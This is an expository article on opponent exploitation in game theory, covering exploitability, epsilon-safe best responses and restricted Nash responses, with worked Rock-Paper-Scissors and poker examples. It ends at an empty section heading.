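# Exploiting a modelled opponent while limiting worst-case loss in multi-agent play

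## Background on equilibrium play, best responses and exploitability

Opponent exploitation means choosing a strategy to profit from another player's particular mistakes, instead of a more cautious strategy that holds up against anybody. Researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence have studied it mostly in two-player games such as Rock-Paper-Scissors and poker. The exploiting player needs an opponent model, which is an estimate of the other player's strategy. ("Opponent" here means any other agent in the game, whether hostile, indifferent or cooperative.) An accurate model can greatly increase the exploiting player's winnings, but relying on a wrong one can lose more than the player expected to gain, because a strategy that punishes one kind of mistake usually has weaknesses that another player can punish. Methods in this field aim to collect much of the profit while limiting the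 possible loss.

### Mixed strategies and the game value

In the simplest kind of game, two players each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and a table gives the payoffs for every pair of actions. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The winner receives 1, the loser receives −1, and both receive 0 in a tie. This is a zero-sum game because the two payoffs always add up to zero.

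A player can pick one action outright, which is a pure strategy, or draw an action at random with fixed probabilities, which is a mixed strategy. If player 1 uses the mixed strategy σ₁ and player 2 uses σ₂, player 1's expected payoff is

$$u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\sum_a\sum_b \sigma_1(a)\,\sigma_2(b)\,R(a,b),$$

where R(a, b) is player 1's payoff when player 1 takes action a and player 2 takes action b.

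A player who knows nothing about the opponent can prepare for the worst. For each available strategy, the player works out the payoff against the opponent who hurts it most, and then picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. Game theorists call this the maximin strategy. The payoff it guarantees is the game value:

$$v_1=\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, every pure strategy guarantees only −1, since some action beats it. A player who instead chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s has an expected payoff of p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These payoffs sum to zero, so the lowest is at most zero, and it equals zero only when r, p and s are equal. Uniform play is therefore the only maximin strategy, and the game value is 0.

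A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can earn more by changing strategy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are the same as the strategies with the best worst-case payoff, by the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives a short argument that every equilibrium strategy has the best worst case. In an equilibrium, the opponent is already playing the reply that hurts the player most. If the player had another strategy with a better worst case, switching to it would raise the player's payoff, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. If a zero-sum game has several equilibria, all of them give a player the same guarantee. These results do not hold in general for games with more players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero.

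### Best responses, gain and exploitability

A best response to an opponent's strategy σ₂ is any strategy with the highest expected payoff against it:

$$BR(\sigma_2)=\arg\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

Two quantities then describe any strategy σ₁. Its gain against a particular opponent is what it earns above the game value, and its exploitability is how far below the game value it falls against the opponent that hurts it most:

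$$\text{gain}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)-v_1,\qquad \text{ex}(\sigma_1)=v_1-\min_{\sigma_2'}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2').$$

Terminology varies between papers. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) uses the term "exploitation" for the gain, which is easy to confuse with exploitability. A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε, so an equilibrium strategy is 0-safe.

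Consider a player whose model of the opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors is rock with probability 1/2, paper with probability 1/4 and scissors with probability 1/4. Against that model, paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.25. The other options do worse:

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
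| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pure paper is the best response. No mixture can beat it, because a mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs in the first three rows. Paper gains 0.25 per round if the model is right, but its exploitability is 1, the loss per round against an opponent who always plays scissors. Uniform play has zero expected gain and zero exploitability. A range of other mixtures has intermediate gains and exploitability.

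Exploitability measures only a strategy's worst case, so two strategies with the same exploitability can perform very differently against the same opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, this player loses 0.25 per round on average. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the player would instead win 0.25 per round, yet both strategies have an exploitability of 0.25. Schmid gives a similar example from chess, where a strong program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

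### Why an equilibrium player may win little

An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game value on average against any opponent. In a game like poker, where one seat has an advantage, a player who plays it and takes both seats equally often cannot lose in expectation, though they can still lose individual hands.

The guarantee does not ensure a profit against a weak opponent. Uniform play in Rock-Paper-Scissors has an expected score of zero even against someone who plays rock every time. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, show the effect of this in a tournament. They used the programs from the first International RoShamBo (Rock-Paper-Scissors) Programming Competition, 24 of which modelled their opponents and one of which played at random. Every pair played 1,000 games, and the scores were averaged over fifty tournaments. The random player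 came 20th of 25 because it broke even with every program, including the weakest ones, which most of its rivals beat.

An equilibrium player does better in poker, where some mistakes lose money even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. For example, a player who always folds loses money to any opponent. But Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) point out in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that always raising would earn far more from such a player than an equilibrium strategy does, because the equilibrium strategy sometimes folds its own bad hands. Li and Huang (2026) build on this observation in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, starting from the fact that equilibrium play can forgo most of the value a flawed opponent offers.

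### Sequential games with hidden information

Poker is usually described as a tree rather than a payoff table, because players act in turn, chance deals the cards, and each player sees only part of the situation. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is an action or a deal, and each end point gives the payoffs. An information set is a group of game situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. For example, a player who holds a king and faces a bet is in the same information set whichever card the opponent holds. A strategy assigns a probability to every available action at each of the player's information sets. Researchers usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done.

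Rock-Paper-Scissors also fits this description. One player moves first and hides the choice, so the second player has a single information set containing three situations. To find a best response, the second player must know how often the first player chose each action. Similarly, the right reply to a bet in poker depends on how the opponent would have played each possible hand up to that point. Given the opponent's whole strategy, a program can compute a best response in time proportional to the size of the tree.

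A player can mix two strategies in a sequential game by tossing a coin before the hand and then following one strategy throughout. The expected payoff is then the average of the two strategies' payoffs. Averaging the action probabilities at each information set gives a different result. Suppose a player must choose a certain action twice in a row to reach some point in the tree. One strategy chooses it with probability 0.8 each time, and the other with probability 0.2. The two strategies reach that point with probabilities 0.64 and 0.04, so the coin toss reaches it with probability 0.34. Averaging at each step gives each choice a probability of 0.5, so the player reaches that point with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

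The usual way to compute an equilibrium in such games is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Two simulated players play the game repeatedly. At each information set, the algorithm tracks the regret for every action, which is a running total of how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there. It weights each entry in the total by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to that point. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or uniformly if no regret is positive. The strategies may keep changing from round to round, but their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. Once both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from their average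 strategy. Li and Huang use a later variant, CFR+, in their 2026 experiments.

### The three poker games and their unit of account

Most experiments on opponent exploitation use one of three poker games, all for two players.

Kuhn poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second may check or bet one chip. A player who faces a bet must call or fold. Unless someone folds, the higher card wins. Schmid counts 64 possible histories of play, few enough for a person to work through.

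Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) constructed Leduc hold'em in *Bayes' Bluff* as a small version of real poker. The deck has six cards, three ranks in each of two suits. Each player puts in 1 chip and receives a private card, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up one shared card, and the players bet again. Raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets per round. The game has 9,487 histories, few enough for a computer to calculate gain and exploitability exactly.

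Texas hold'em is a poker game in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones over four rounds of betting. In the limit version, bets are fixed at 10 units in the first two rounds and 20 in the last two, with at most four bets per round. The two-player limit game has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Researchers have therefore often worked in an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical.

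Hold'em results are usually given in thousandths of a small bet per hand (mb/h), where a small bet is the 10-unit bet used in the early rounds. Before the deal, one player must put in 5 units and the other 10. A player who always folds and alternates between the two seats therefore loses 7.5 units per hand on average, or 750 mb/h. Johanson and Bowling suggest that a strong player can realistically hope to win 50 mb/h. In a short match, luck outweighs differences of this size. The standard deviation is about 6,000 mb per hand, so detecting a 10 mb/h advantage with 95 per cent confidence can take more than a million hands.

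Zinkevich and colleagues ran their algorithm for two billion rounds on an abstraction with about 1.65 × 10¹² states and computed a strategy with an exploitability of 2.2 mb/h within that abstraction. This figure applies only to opponents who play within the same abstraction, and an opponent who distinguishes more hands may be able to win more.

The unit also measures how much an equilibrium player forgoes by not exploiting an opponent's mistakes. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested a near-equilibrium program against A60, a badly flawed program from an earlier attempt at exploitive play. The near-equilibrium program won 93 mb/h. A response tailored to A60 won 2,170 mb/h but lost to every other program in the test.

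### How an opponent model goes wrong

An opponent model can fail because it is based on too little data, because the opponent changes, or because the opponent fakes a weakness to provoke a response. Ge and colleagues treat all three as practical obstacles to exploitation.

Data are scarce in any game against people. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues note in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* that such matches last a few hundred hands at most, whereas Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million hands to build the models behind their tailored responses. Folding limits the data further, because a folded hand ends without revealing the opponent's cards. The difficulty arises even in Rock-Paper-Scissors. A player who sees four rocks, two papers and two scissors in eight throws might adopt exactly the model in the example above. An opponent following that model would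 produce those counts about 10 per cent of the time, and one choosing uniformly at random would do so about 6 per cent of the time, so the eight throws hardly distinguish the two.

Having plenty of data on an opponent helps only while the opponent's strategy stays the same. Southey and colleagues assume in their poker model that the opponent's strategy doesn't change, an assumption they call unrealistic. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, the payoff from always playing paper is the opponent's probability of playing rock minus their probability of playing scissors. If the opponent swaps those two probabilities, a gain of 0.25 becomes a loss of 0.25.

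Deception is harder to deal with, because more observation only strengthens the agent's confidence in the wrong model. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem. For example, an agent using fictitious play counts the opponent's past actions and plays the best response to those frequencies. An opponent who follows the example's model for forty rounds loses at most 10 points in expectation. After that, the opponent can run the same counts, predict the agent's next action and play whatever beats it. This wins a full point per round, except when the counts are tied. Without ties, the opponent recovers its expected losses within ten rounds and gains a point in every later round.

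## How the assumed class of opponents sets payoff and risk

A player who doubts an opponent model can prepare for a set of strategies, called the assumed class, rather than trust the model completely or ignore it. The class might contain the modelled strategy and similar ones, or every strategy that includes a certain kind of mistake. A smaller class allows a higher guaranteed payoff, but the guarantee doesn't apply if the opponent's actual strategy is outside the class.

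### The payoff a class guarantees

Write S for the assumed class. The highest payoff a player can guarantee against every opponent in S is

$$V(S)=\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2\in S}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

If S contains every possible strategy, V(S) is the game value. If S contains only the model, V(S) is the payoff of a best response to the model.

Removing opponents from S never lowers V(S). If T is a smaller class inside S, then for any strategy σ₁, the opponent in T who hurts σ₁ most also belongs to S, so the worst payoff over T is at least as high as the worst payoff over S. This includes the strategy that is best for S, so V(T) ≥ V(S). The two values can be equal, for example when the removed opponents were never the most harmful to any strategy.

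Zhang and Morsky (2025), in *Worst-case control via linear programming*, compute V(S) for a class made up of all mixtures of finitely many strategies τ₁, …, τₖ. The payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its ingredients, so the player only has to check the strategies on the list. This gives a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

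$$\max_{\sigma_1,\,w}\; w\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_1(\sigma_1,\tau_j)\ge w\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_a\sigma_1(a)=1,\qquad \sigma_1(a)\ge 0.$$

Suppose the class S contains every strategy whose three probabilities are each within δ of those in the previous section's Rock-Paper-Scissors model (rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4). Reducing δ shrinks the class.

| δ | A best strategy for the class | V(S) | Exploitability |
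|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.067 | 1/3 |
| 0.05 | Paper | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0 | Paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The worst opponent in the class for pure paper plays rock less often than the model by δ and scissors more often by δ, so paper guarantees 0.25 − 2δ. The mixture of rock and paper earns 2/3 against rock and loses 1/3 against either of the other actions, so its expected payoff is the opponent's probability of rock minus 1/3, which is at least 1/6 − δ. No strategy guarantees more than this at δ = 0.10, because the class then includes an opponent (rock 0.4, paper 0.267, scissors 0.333) against whom no strategy earns more than 0.067. Once δ reaches 1/6, the class includes uniform play, against which no strategy has a positive expected payoff.

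*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) argues for classes of this kind. It says that a player who is fairly confident in a model would be "excessively conservative" to prepare for an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy, and that it is more reasonable to test how well a strategy does against an opponent who differs slightly from the model. This argument is good if the model's errors come from limited data, but much weaker if the opponent is faking a weakness, since their real strategy may be far from the model.

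The measure of distance used to define the class also matters. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, centre each player's class of opponents on the behaviour expected in equilibrium and measure distance by the cost of shifting probability from one action to another. A radius of zero gives a Nash equilibrium, and an unlimited radius gives maximin strategies. They reject the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common way of comparing probability distributions, because it cannot handle an opponent who takes an action the expected strategy never uses.

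In one example, an autonomous car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. In one equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits. If the family crosses anyway, the car's payoff drops to −50 and the family's to −100, so even a small chance of their crossing greatly lowers the car's expected payoff. Under the maximin strategies, the car stops and the family waits, so neither moves forward. With a moderate radius, the car slows down while the family waits, a sensible outcome that neither standard approach selects.

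### Losses outside the class

V(S) does not measure how a strategy performs against opponents outside S. In the example above, when δ is exactly 1/12, pure paper and the mixture of rock and paper both guarantee 1/12 against opponents in S, but an opponent outside S can take 1 point per round from pure paper and only 1/3 from the mixture. Anyone who reports a guarantee for a class should therefore also report the strategy's exploitability.

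The player may lose little if the opponent falls outside the assumed class. Zhang and Morsky consider a partly malicious opponent, who secures a minimum payoff for himself and then does as much harm as he can. In their numerical example, which is not a zero-sum game, the other player can guarantee −33.48 against anybody. If the opponent insists on a minimum of about −53.89, he has fewer strategies available, and the player's guarantee rises to −31.73. One strategy this excludes is always choosing the third of his four actions, against which the player's new strategy would earn about −34.1, based on the published payoffs. The player thus gains 1.75 if the assumption is right and gives up about 0.7 in the worst case if it is wrong.

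Poker programs have fared much worse. Johanson and colleagues built a tailored response to each of seven programs, then played each response against all seven and a near-equilibrium program. The response to A60 lost 701 mb/h to A80, which was another failed attempt at exploitive play. It lost an average of 142 mb/h across all eight opponents, even counting its huge win over A60. The best of the seven responses gained an average of 3 mb/h, while the near-equilibrium program gained 56.

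A response can win noticeably less against an opponent that is very similar to the one it was designed for. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, were produced by the same algorithm with the same abstraction and differed only in how long the algorithm had run. The response designed for S1399 won 75 mb/h against S1239, while the response designed for S1239 won 106 mb/h.

### Setting the risk first

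Instead of choosing a class and accepting whatever exploitability results, a player can decide how much to risk and then look for the most profitable strategy within that limit. McCracken and Bowling proposed this in 2004. They write SAFE(ε) for the set of all ε-safe strategies, and choose from it the strategy that does best against the model σ̂₂:

$$\sigma_1^{\varepsilon}\in\arg\max_{\sigma_1\in \mathrm{SAFE}(\varepsilon)}u_1(\sigma_1,\hat\sigma_2).$$

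An ε-safe best response is the strategy that earns the most against the model among those whose worst-case payoff is at most ε below the game value. At ε = 0, only equilibrium strategies qualify. Once ε reaches the difference between the game value and the lowest payoff in the game, every strategy qualifies, so the ε-safe best response is an ordinary best response.

In a game with a payoff table, the ε-safe best response is also the solution of a linear program:

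$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\sigma_1}\quad & \sum_a\sum_b\sigma_1(a)\,\hat\sigma_2(b)\,R(a,b)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a\sigma_1(a)\,R(a,b)\ge v_1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every opponent action } b,\\ & \sum_a\sigma_1(a)=1,\qquad \sigma_1(a)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The model appears only in the first line. The constraints cover every action the opponent has, so the loss limit holds however inaccurate the model is. Guo (2026) states more generally, in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, that any procedure that picks from the safe set, using any model or data, keeps the worst-case expected payoff above the limit. By contrast, Li and Huang point out that when an agent just acts on a learned model, its exposure is whatever the model implies.

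The same approach works in sequential games if each variable is the probability that the player chooses every action in a given sequence. Expected payoffs are linear in these probabilities, and Guo shows that linear constraints still describe the safe strategies. However, the program becomes large because it needs variables and constraints for both players' information sets. Johanson and colleagues judged the method infeasible even for moderately sized games, so they developed restricted Nash responses. These make the same kind of trade-off by setting a probability p that the opponent follows the model, so the player does not have to specify ε directly.

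### Why the early risk buys the most

Let g(ε) be the gain that an ε-safe best response makes against the model. A larger ε admits more strategies, so g never falls as ε rises. The function g is also concave, so each additional unit of risk adds no more gain than the one before.

The proof mixes two solutions. Suppose σ is the best strategy at risk ε₁ and τ is the best at risk ε₂. Before the game, the player tosses a biased coin and follows σ with probability λ and τ otherwise. Against any opponent, the expected payoff is at least

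$$\lambda(v_1-\varepsilon_1)+(1-\lambda)(v_1-\varepsilon_2)=v_1-\big(\lambda\varepsilon_1+(1-\lambda)\varepsilon_2\big),$$

so the exploitability of the mixture is at most λε₁ + (1−λ)ε₂. Its gain against the model is λg(ε₁) + (1−λ)g(ε₂). The best strategy at that level of risk must do at least as well, and hence

$$g\big(\lambda\varepsilon_1+(1-\lambda)\varepsilon_2\big)\ge\lambda g(\varepsilon_1)+(1-\lambda)g(\varepsilon_2).$$

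In a finite game, the curve is piecewise linear because g is the optimal value of a linear program whose constraint bounds change linearly with ε. Guo uses the same mixing argument for a different goal, learning how an opponent plays in situations where a fold would normally hide their cards. The highest probability with which a safe player can steer the game towards such a situation is also concave in the permitted loss.

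The Rock-Paper-Scissors curve is short enough to derive by hand. Let the player choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The gain against the model is (p − s)/4. An opponent who always plays scissors wins p − r per round on average, and one who always plays paper wins r − s, so an ε-safe strategy must satisfy

$$p-r\le\varepsilon,\qquad r-s\le\varepsilon.$$

Adding these gives p − s ≤ 2ε, so the gain is at most ε/2. The player reaches this limit with r = 1/3, p = 1/3 + ε and s = 1/3 − ε. The probability of scissors reaches zero at ε = 1/3.

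Beyond that point, the player can only increase paper at the expense of rock. Since p − r ≤ ε and p + r ≤ 1, the probability of paper is at most (1+ε)/2, and the gain is at most (1+ε)/8. The strategy r = (1−ε)/2, p = (1+ε)/2, s = 0 achieves it. The full curve is

$$g(\varepsilon)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon/2 & 0\le\varepsilon\le 1/3,\\ (1+\varepsilon)/8 & 1/3\le\varepsilon\le 1.\end{cases}$$

Each unit of risk buys half a unit of gain at first, but only an eighth after ε = 1/3.

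A simpler way to limit risk is to play the best response with probability q and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. Johanson and Bowling use this as a baseline and note that it gives a linear trade-off between gain and exploitability. In the example, playing paper with probability q and uniformly at random otherwise has an exploitability of q and a gain of q/4.

| Exploitability | ε-safe best response (rock, paper, scissors) | Its gain | Gain from mixing paper and uniform play |
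|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.333, 0.433, 0.233 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At a risk of 1/3, the safe best response wins 2/3 per round against an opponent who always plays rock, twice the mixture's 1/3. The mixture loses 1/3 to an opponent who always plays scissors but breaks even against one who always plays paper, so it leaves part of its permitted risk unused. The safe best response loses 1/3 to both in exchange for its larger gain against rock. McCracken and Bowling similarly note that algorithms that can only switch between a safe strategy and a model's recommended action exclude most of the strategies that the loss limit allows.

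The curve shows the gain against the modelled opponent, and the gain against the real one may differ. For ε up to 1/3, the safe best response earns an average of ε(3x − 1) against an opponent who plays rock with probability x. It therefore wins on average against anyone who plays rock more than a third of the time, however they split their other moves between paper and scissors. If they play rock less than a third of the time, it loses on average, and the loss grows with ε.

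### Opponents who make predictable mistakes

A theory of how people err can also define the class. In the quantal response model, players choose better actions more often, but don't always choose the best one. The most common version gives each opponent action b the probability

$$QR(\sigma_1)(b)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_2(\sigma_1,b)}}{\sum_{b'}e^{\lambda u_2(\sigma_1,b')}},$$

where u₂(σ₁, b) is the opponent's expected payoff from b. (The λ here is unrelated to the coin toss above.) At λ = 0, the opponent plays at random, and as λ grows, they approach a best response. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, studied how a fully rational player should exploit such an opponent.

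This opponent reacts to the player's own strategy, so the player's best choice is the strategy σ₁ that maximises u₁(σ₁, QR(σ₁)). Milec and colleagues call this a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economic model in which one side commits first and the other responds. A shortcut is to find what they call a quantal Nash equilibrium, where the player's strategy is a best response to the behaviour it provokes. This only ensures that the player could not gain by switching strategy if the opponent's behaviour stayed the same.

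A small made-up game shows how the shortcut can fail. The player chooses X or Y, and the opponent chooses A or B. The player receives 10 points if the choices are X and B, and 0 otherwise, so B is a mistake for the opponent. Let λ = 1. Because the opponent always has some chance of choosing B, the best response is to play X every time. But then the opponent loses 10 points by choosing B, so they choose it about once in 22,000 rounds, and the player earns roughly 0.0005 points per round. If the player chooses X only one time in eight, the opponent loses an average of 1.25 points by choosing B, so they choose it 22 per cent of the time, and the player earns 0.28 points per round.

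Playing X one time in eight is also an equilibrium strategy in this game, so the shortcut does worse than an equilibrium strategy. Milec and colleagues prove that for every λ there are zero-sum games in which this happens, including games with a unique equilibrium. In their experiments, the quantal Nash strategy usually did better than equilibrium play but was highly exploitable.

Finding the quantal Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard in sequential games, even zero-sum ones, so no efficient method is likely to work for all large games. The researchers therefore tried a compromise called restricted quantal response. During the computation, the simulated opponent follows the quantal model with probability p and plays a best response otherwise, and the algorithm adjusts p to increase the gain. They tested it on a version of Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, with almost 100 million histories:

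| Method | Gain against the quantal opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate equilibrium | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Quantal Nash | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Restricted quantal response | 2.412 | 3.849 |

The restricted method beat the shortcut on both measures. Its exploitability was still more than thirty times that of the approximate equilibrium, which is a lot of risk to accept for doubling the gain unless the player has good reason to trust the quantal model. Lanzetti and colleagues object more generally that quantal models offer no protection when opponents depart from the predicted behaviour.

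*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) builds some protection into the class of opponents by assuming that they play rationally with a set probability and may do anything otherwise. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent pursuing their own interest already does the player as much harm as possible, so the distinction between rational and arbitrary play matters mainly in other games.

### Target classes for learning algorithms

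In a repeated game, an agent can start without a model and learn about its opponent as it plays. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed judging such agents against a target class chosen by the designer. For any small tolerance η, an algorithm must meet three conditions with high probability after enough rounds:

- Against an opponent in the target class, its average payoff is within η of what a best response would earn.
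- Against any opponent, its average payoff is no more than η below the maximin value.
- Against a copy of itself, it does about as well as in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

The number of rounds needed may grow only polynomially as η and the permitted chance of failure shrink.

Their own algorithm targets stationary opponents, who draw every action from the same distribution. It compares the opponent's early actions with more recent ones and plays a best response if the two distributions are close. It switches to the maximin strategy whenever its average payoff falls too low. In a tournament over many kinds of games, it earned the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself.

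A learning criterion cannot demand a best response to every possible opponent, because no algorithm can achieve it. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) show this in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. Suppose two possible opponents both start by cooperating, but one defects forever once the agent defects, and the other defects forever once the agent cooperates. Either first move by the agent makes one of them defect forever, so the agent cannot do as well as possible against both. Their criterion therefore measures performance only after an initial period of exploration.

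The choice of target class can greatly affect the agent's payoff even when the safety condition holds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to any stationary opponent is to defect every round. A tit-for-tat opponent is not stationary, because it copies the agent's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns about 1 per round and constant cooperation earns 3. Since 1 is also the maximin value, an agent that assumes a stationary opponent can satisfy the safety condition and still miss two thirds of the available payoff.

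In *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, Chakraborty and Stone (2010) present CMLeS, an algorithm that targets a wider class of opponents: those whose next action depends on at most the last K rounds, where K can be any number up to a preset limit. CMLeS builds a model for each memory length and looks for the shortest one beyond which longer models don't predict noticeably differently. It then computes a near-best response to that model. If no memory length fits, it plays the maximin strategy.

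Widening the class in this way makes learning slower. A three-player Prisoner's Dilemma has 8⁵ = 32,768 possible five-round histories and more than a billion ten-round ones. Chakraborty and Stone capped the opponents' memory at ten rounds and tested CMLeS against opponents who defected if it had defected in any of the last five. CMLeS identified the memory length in about 2,000 rounds and played nearly optimally after 16,000. When the opponents followed this rule only half the time and otherwise played at random, it needed about 30,000 rounds. An earlier algorithm that had to visit every ten-round history was still exploring when the tests ended.

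The safety guarantee of CMLeS holds against every opponent except one who knows exactly how the algorithm makes decisions and can plan to fool it. It is also weaker than the guarantee of an ε-safe strategy, which limits the expected loss in every round. (McCracken and Bowling's algorithm for repeated games adjusts ε during play.) CMLeS's guarantee applies to the long-run average, so it permits heavy losses early in a match. An agent that loses one point in each of its first 1,000 rounds and breaks even afterwards has an average loss of 0.01 after 100,000 rounds.

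## Restricted Nash responses

Restricted Nash responses avoid the large linear program used to compute ε-safe best responses. Johanson and colleagues alter the game so that the opponent must follow the model some of the time, then solve the altered game with ordinary equilibrium software.

### The modified game

Suppose a player has a model of an old version of a poker program and is about to face a new version. The designer has probably fixed some weaknesses and left most of the program unchanged. The player might expect the new version to play 75 per cent of its hands exactly as before, and want protection against anything it does in the other 25 per cent.

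In the modified game, a chance event before each hand determines how the opponent may play. With probability p, the opponent must play the whole hand according to the model σ̂₂. Otherwise, the opponent may play any strategy. Only the opponent learns which case applies, so each of the player's information sets contains situations from both cases, and the player has to act the same way in both.

The opponent's overall strategy is a mixture of the coin-toss kind, which follows the model with probability p and some freely chosen strategy σ₂′ otherwise. The assumed class is the set of all such mixtures:

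$$S_p=\{\mathrm{mix}_p(\hat\sigma_2,\sigma_2') : \sigma_2' \text{ is any strategy of the opponent}\}.$$

A restricted Nash equilibrium is a pair (σ₁\*, σ₂\*) in which σ₁\* is a best response to σ₂\*, and σ₂\* earns the opponent at least as much against σ₁\* as any other strategy in Sₚ. The player's strategy, σ₁\*, is the restricted Nash response.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a strategy belongs to Sₚ if it plays every action with at least p times the model's probability. For the model from the earlier sections (rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4) and p = 3/4, Sₚ contains every strategy that plays rock at least 37.5 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors at least 18.75 per cent each. Raising p shrinks the class from every strategy at p = 0, where the response is an equilibrium strategy, to the model alone at p = 1, where the response is an ordinary best response.

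### Why the response is ε-safe and optimal

The modified game is zero-sum, so the player's equilibrium strategy is the one with the best worst case over Sₚ. The opponent has no choice in the hands where they must follow the model. In the free hands, they can do no more harm than the player's exploitability allows. The worst payoff of a strategy σ₁ over the class is therefore

$$p\,u_1(\sigma_1,\hat\sigma_2)+(1-p)\big(v_1-\mathrm{ex}(\sigma_1)\big)=v_1+p\cdot\mathrm{gain}(\sigma_1,\hat\sigma_2)-(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{ex}(\sigma_1).$$

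Since the game value v₁ is fixed, the restricted Nash response maximises p times the gain minus (1 − p) times the exploitability.

Johanson and colleagues prove that for any p above zero, every restricted Nash response is an ε-safe best response for some ε. Let σ be the response, and let ε be its exploitability. Take any other strategy τ whose exploitability is at most ε. Because σ maximises the weighted difference,

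$$p\cdot\mathrm{gain}(\sigma)-(1-p)\,\varepsilon\;\ge\;p\cdot\mathrm{gain}(\tau)-(1-p)\,\mathrm{ex}(\tau)\;\ge\;p\cdot\mathrm{gain}(\tau)-(1-p)\,\varepsilon.$$

The terms in ε cancel, which leaves gain(σ) ≥ gain(τ). No strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

The theorem does not give ε for a particular p, so a player with a fixed risk limit has to solve the game, measure the exploitability of the resulting strategy and try another p if the exploitability is too high. The theorem also excludes p = 0, where any equilibrium strategy is a solution, including one that wins little against the model. In a finite game, if p is positive but small enough, the solutions are the equilibrium strategies that win the most against the model.

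The same expression gives a limit on exploitability. The player could always choose an equilibrium strategy, which has zero exploitability and a gain of at least zero. The response must do at least as well in the modified game, so p · gain − (1 − p) · ex cannot be negative. For p below 1, this means

$$\mathrm{ex}(\sigma)\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathrm{gain}(\sigma,\hat\sigma_2).$$

At p = 0.5, exploitability is at most equal to the gain, and at p = 0.9 it is at most nine times the gain. The formula uses the gain against the model, which the player can calculate, so the limit holds even if the model is wrong.

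In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) prove a version of this bound for a method that solves large games in stages. They note that it also holds for ordinary restricted Nash responses, although as far as they know the original paper does not mention it. The bound was very loose in their Leduc hold'em experiments. With p = 0.5, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain.

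### Choosing p in Rock-Paper-Scissors

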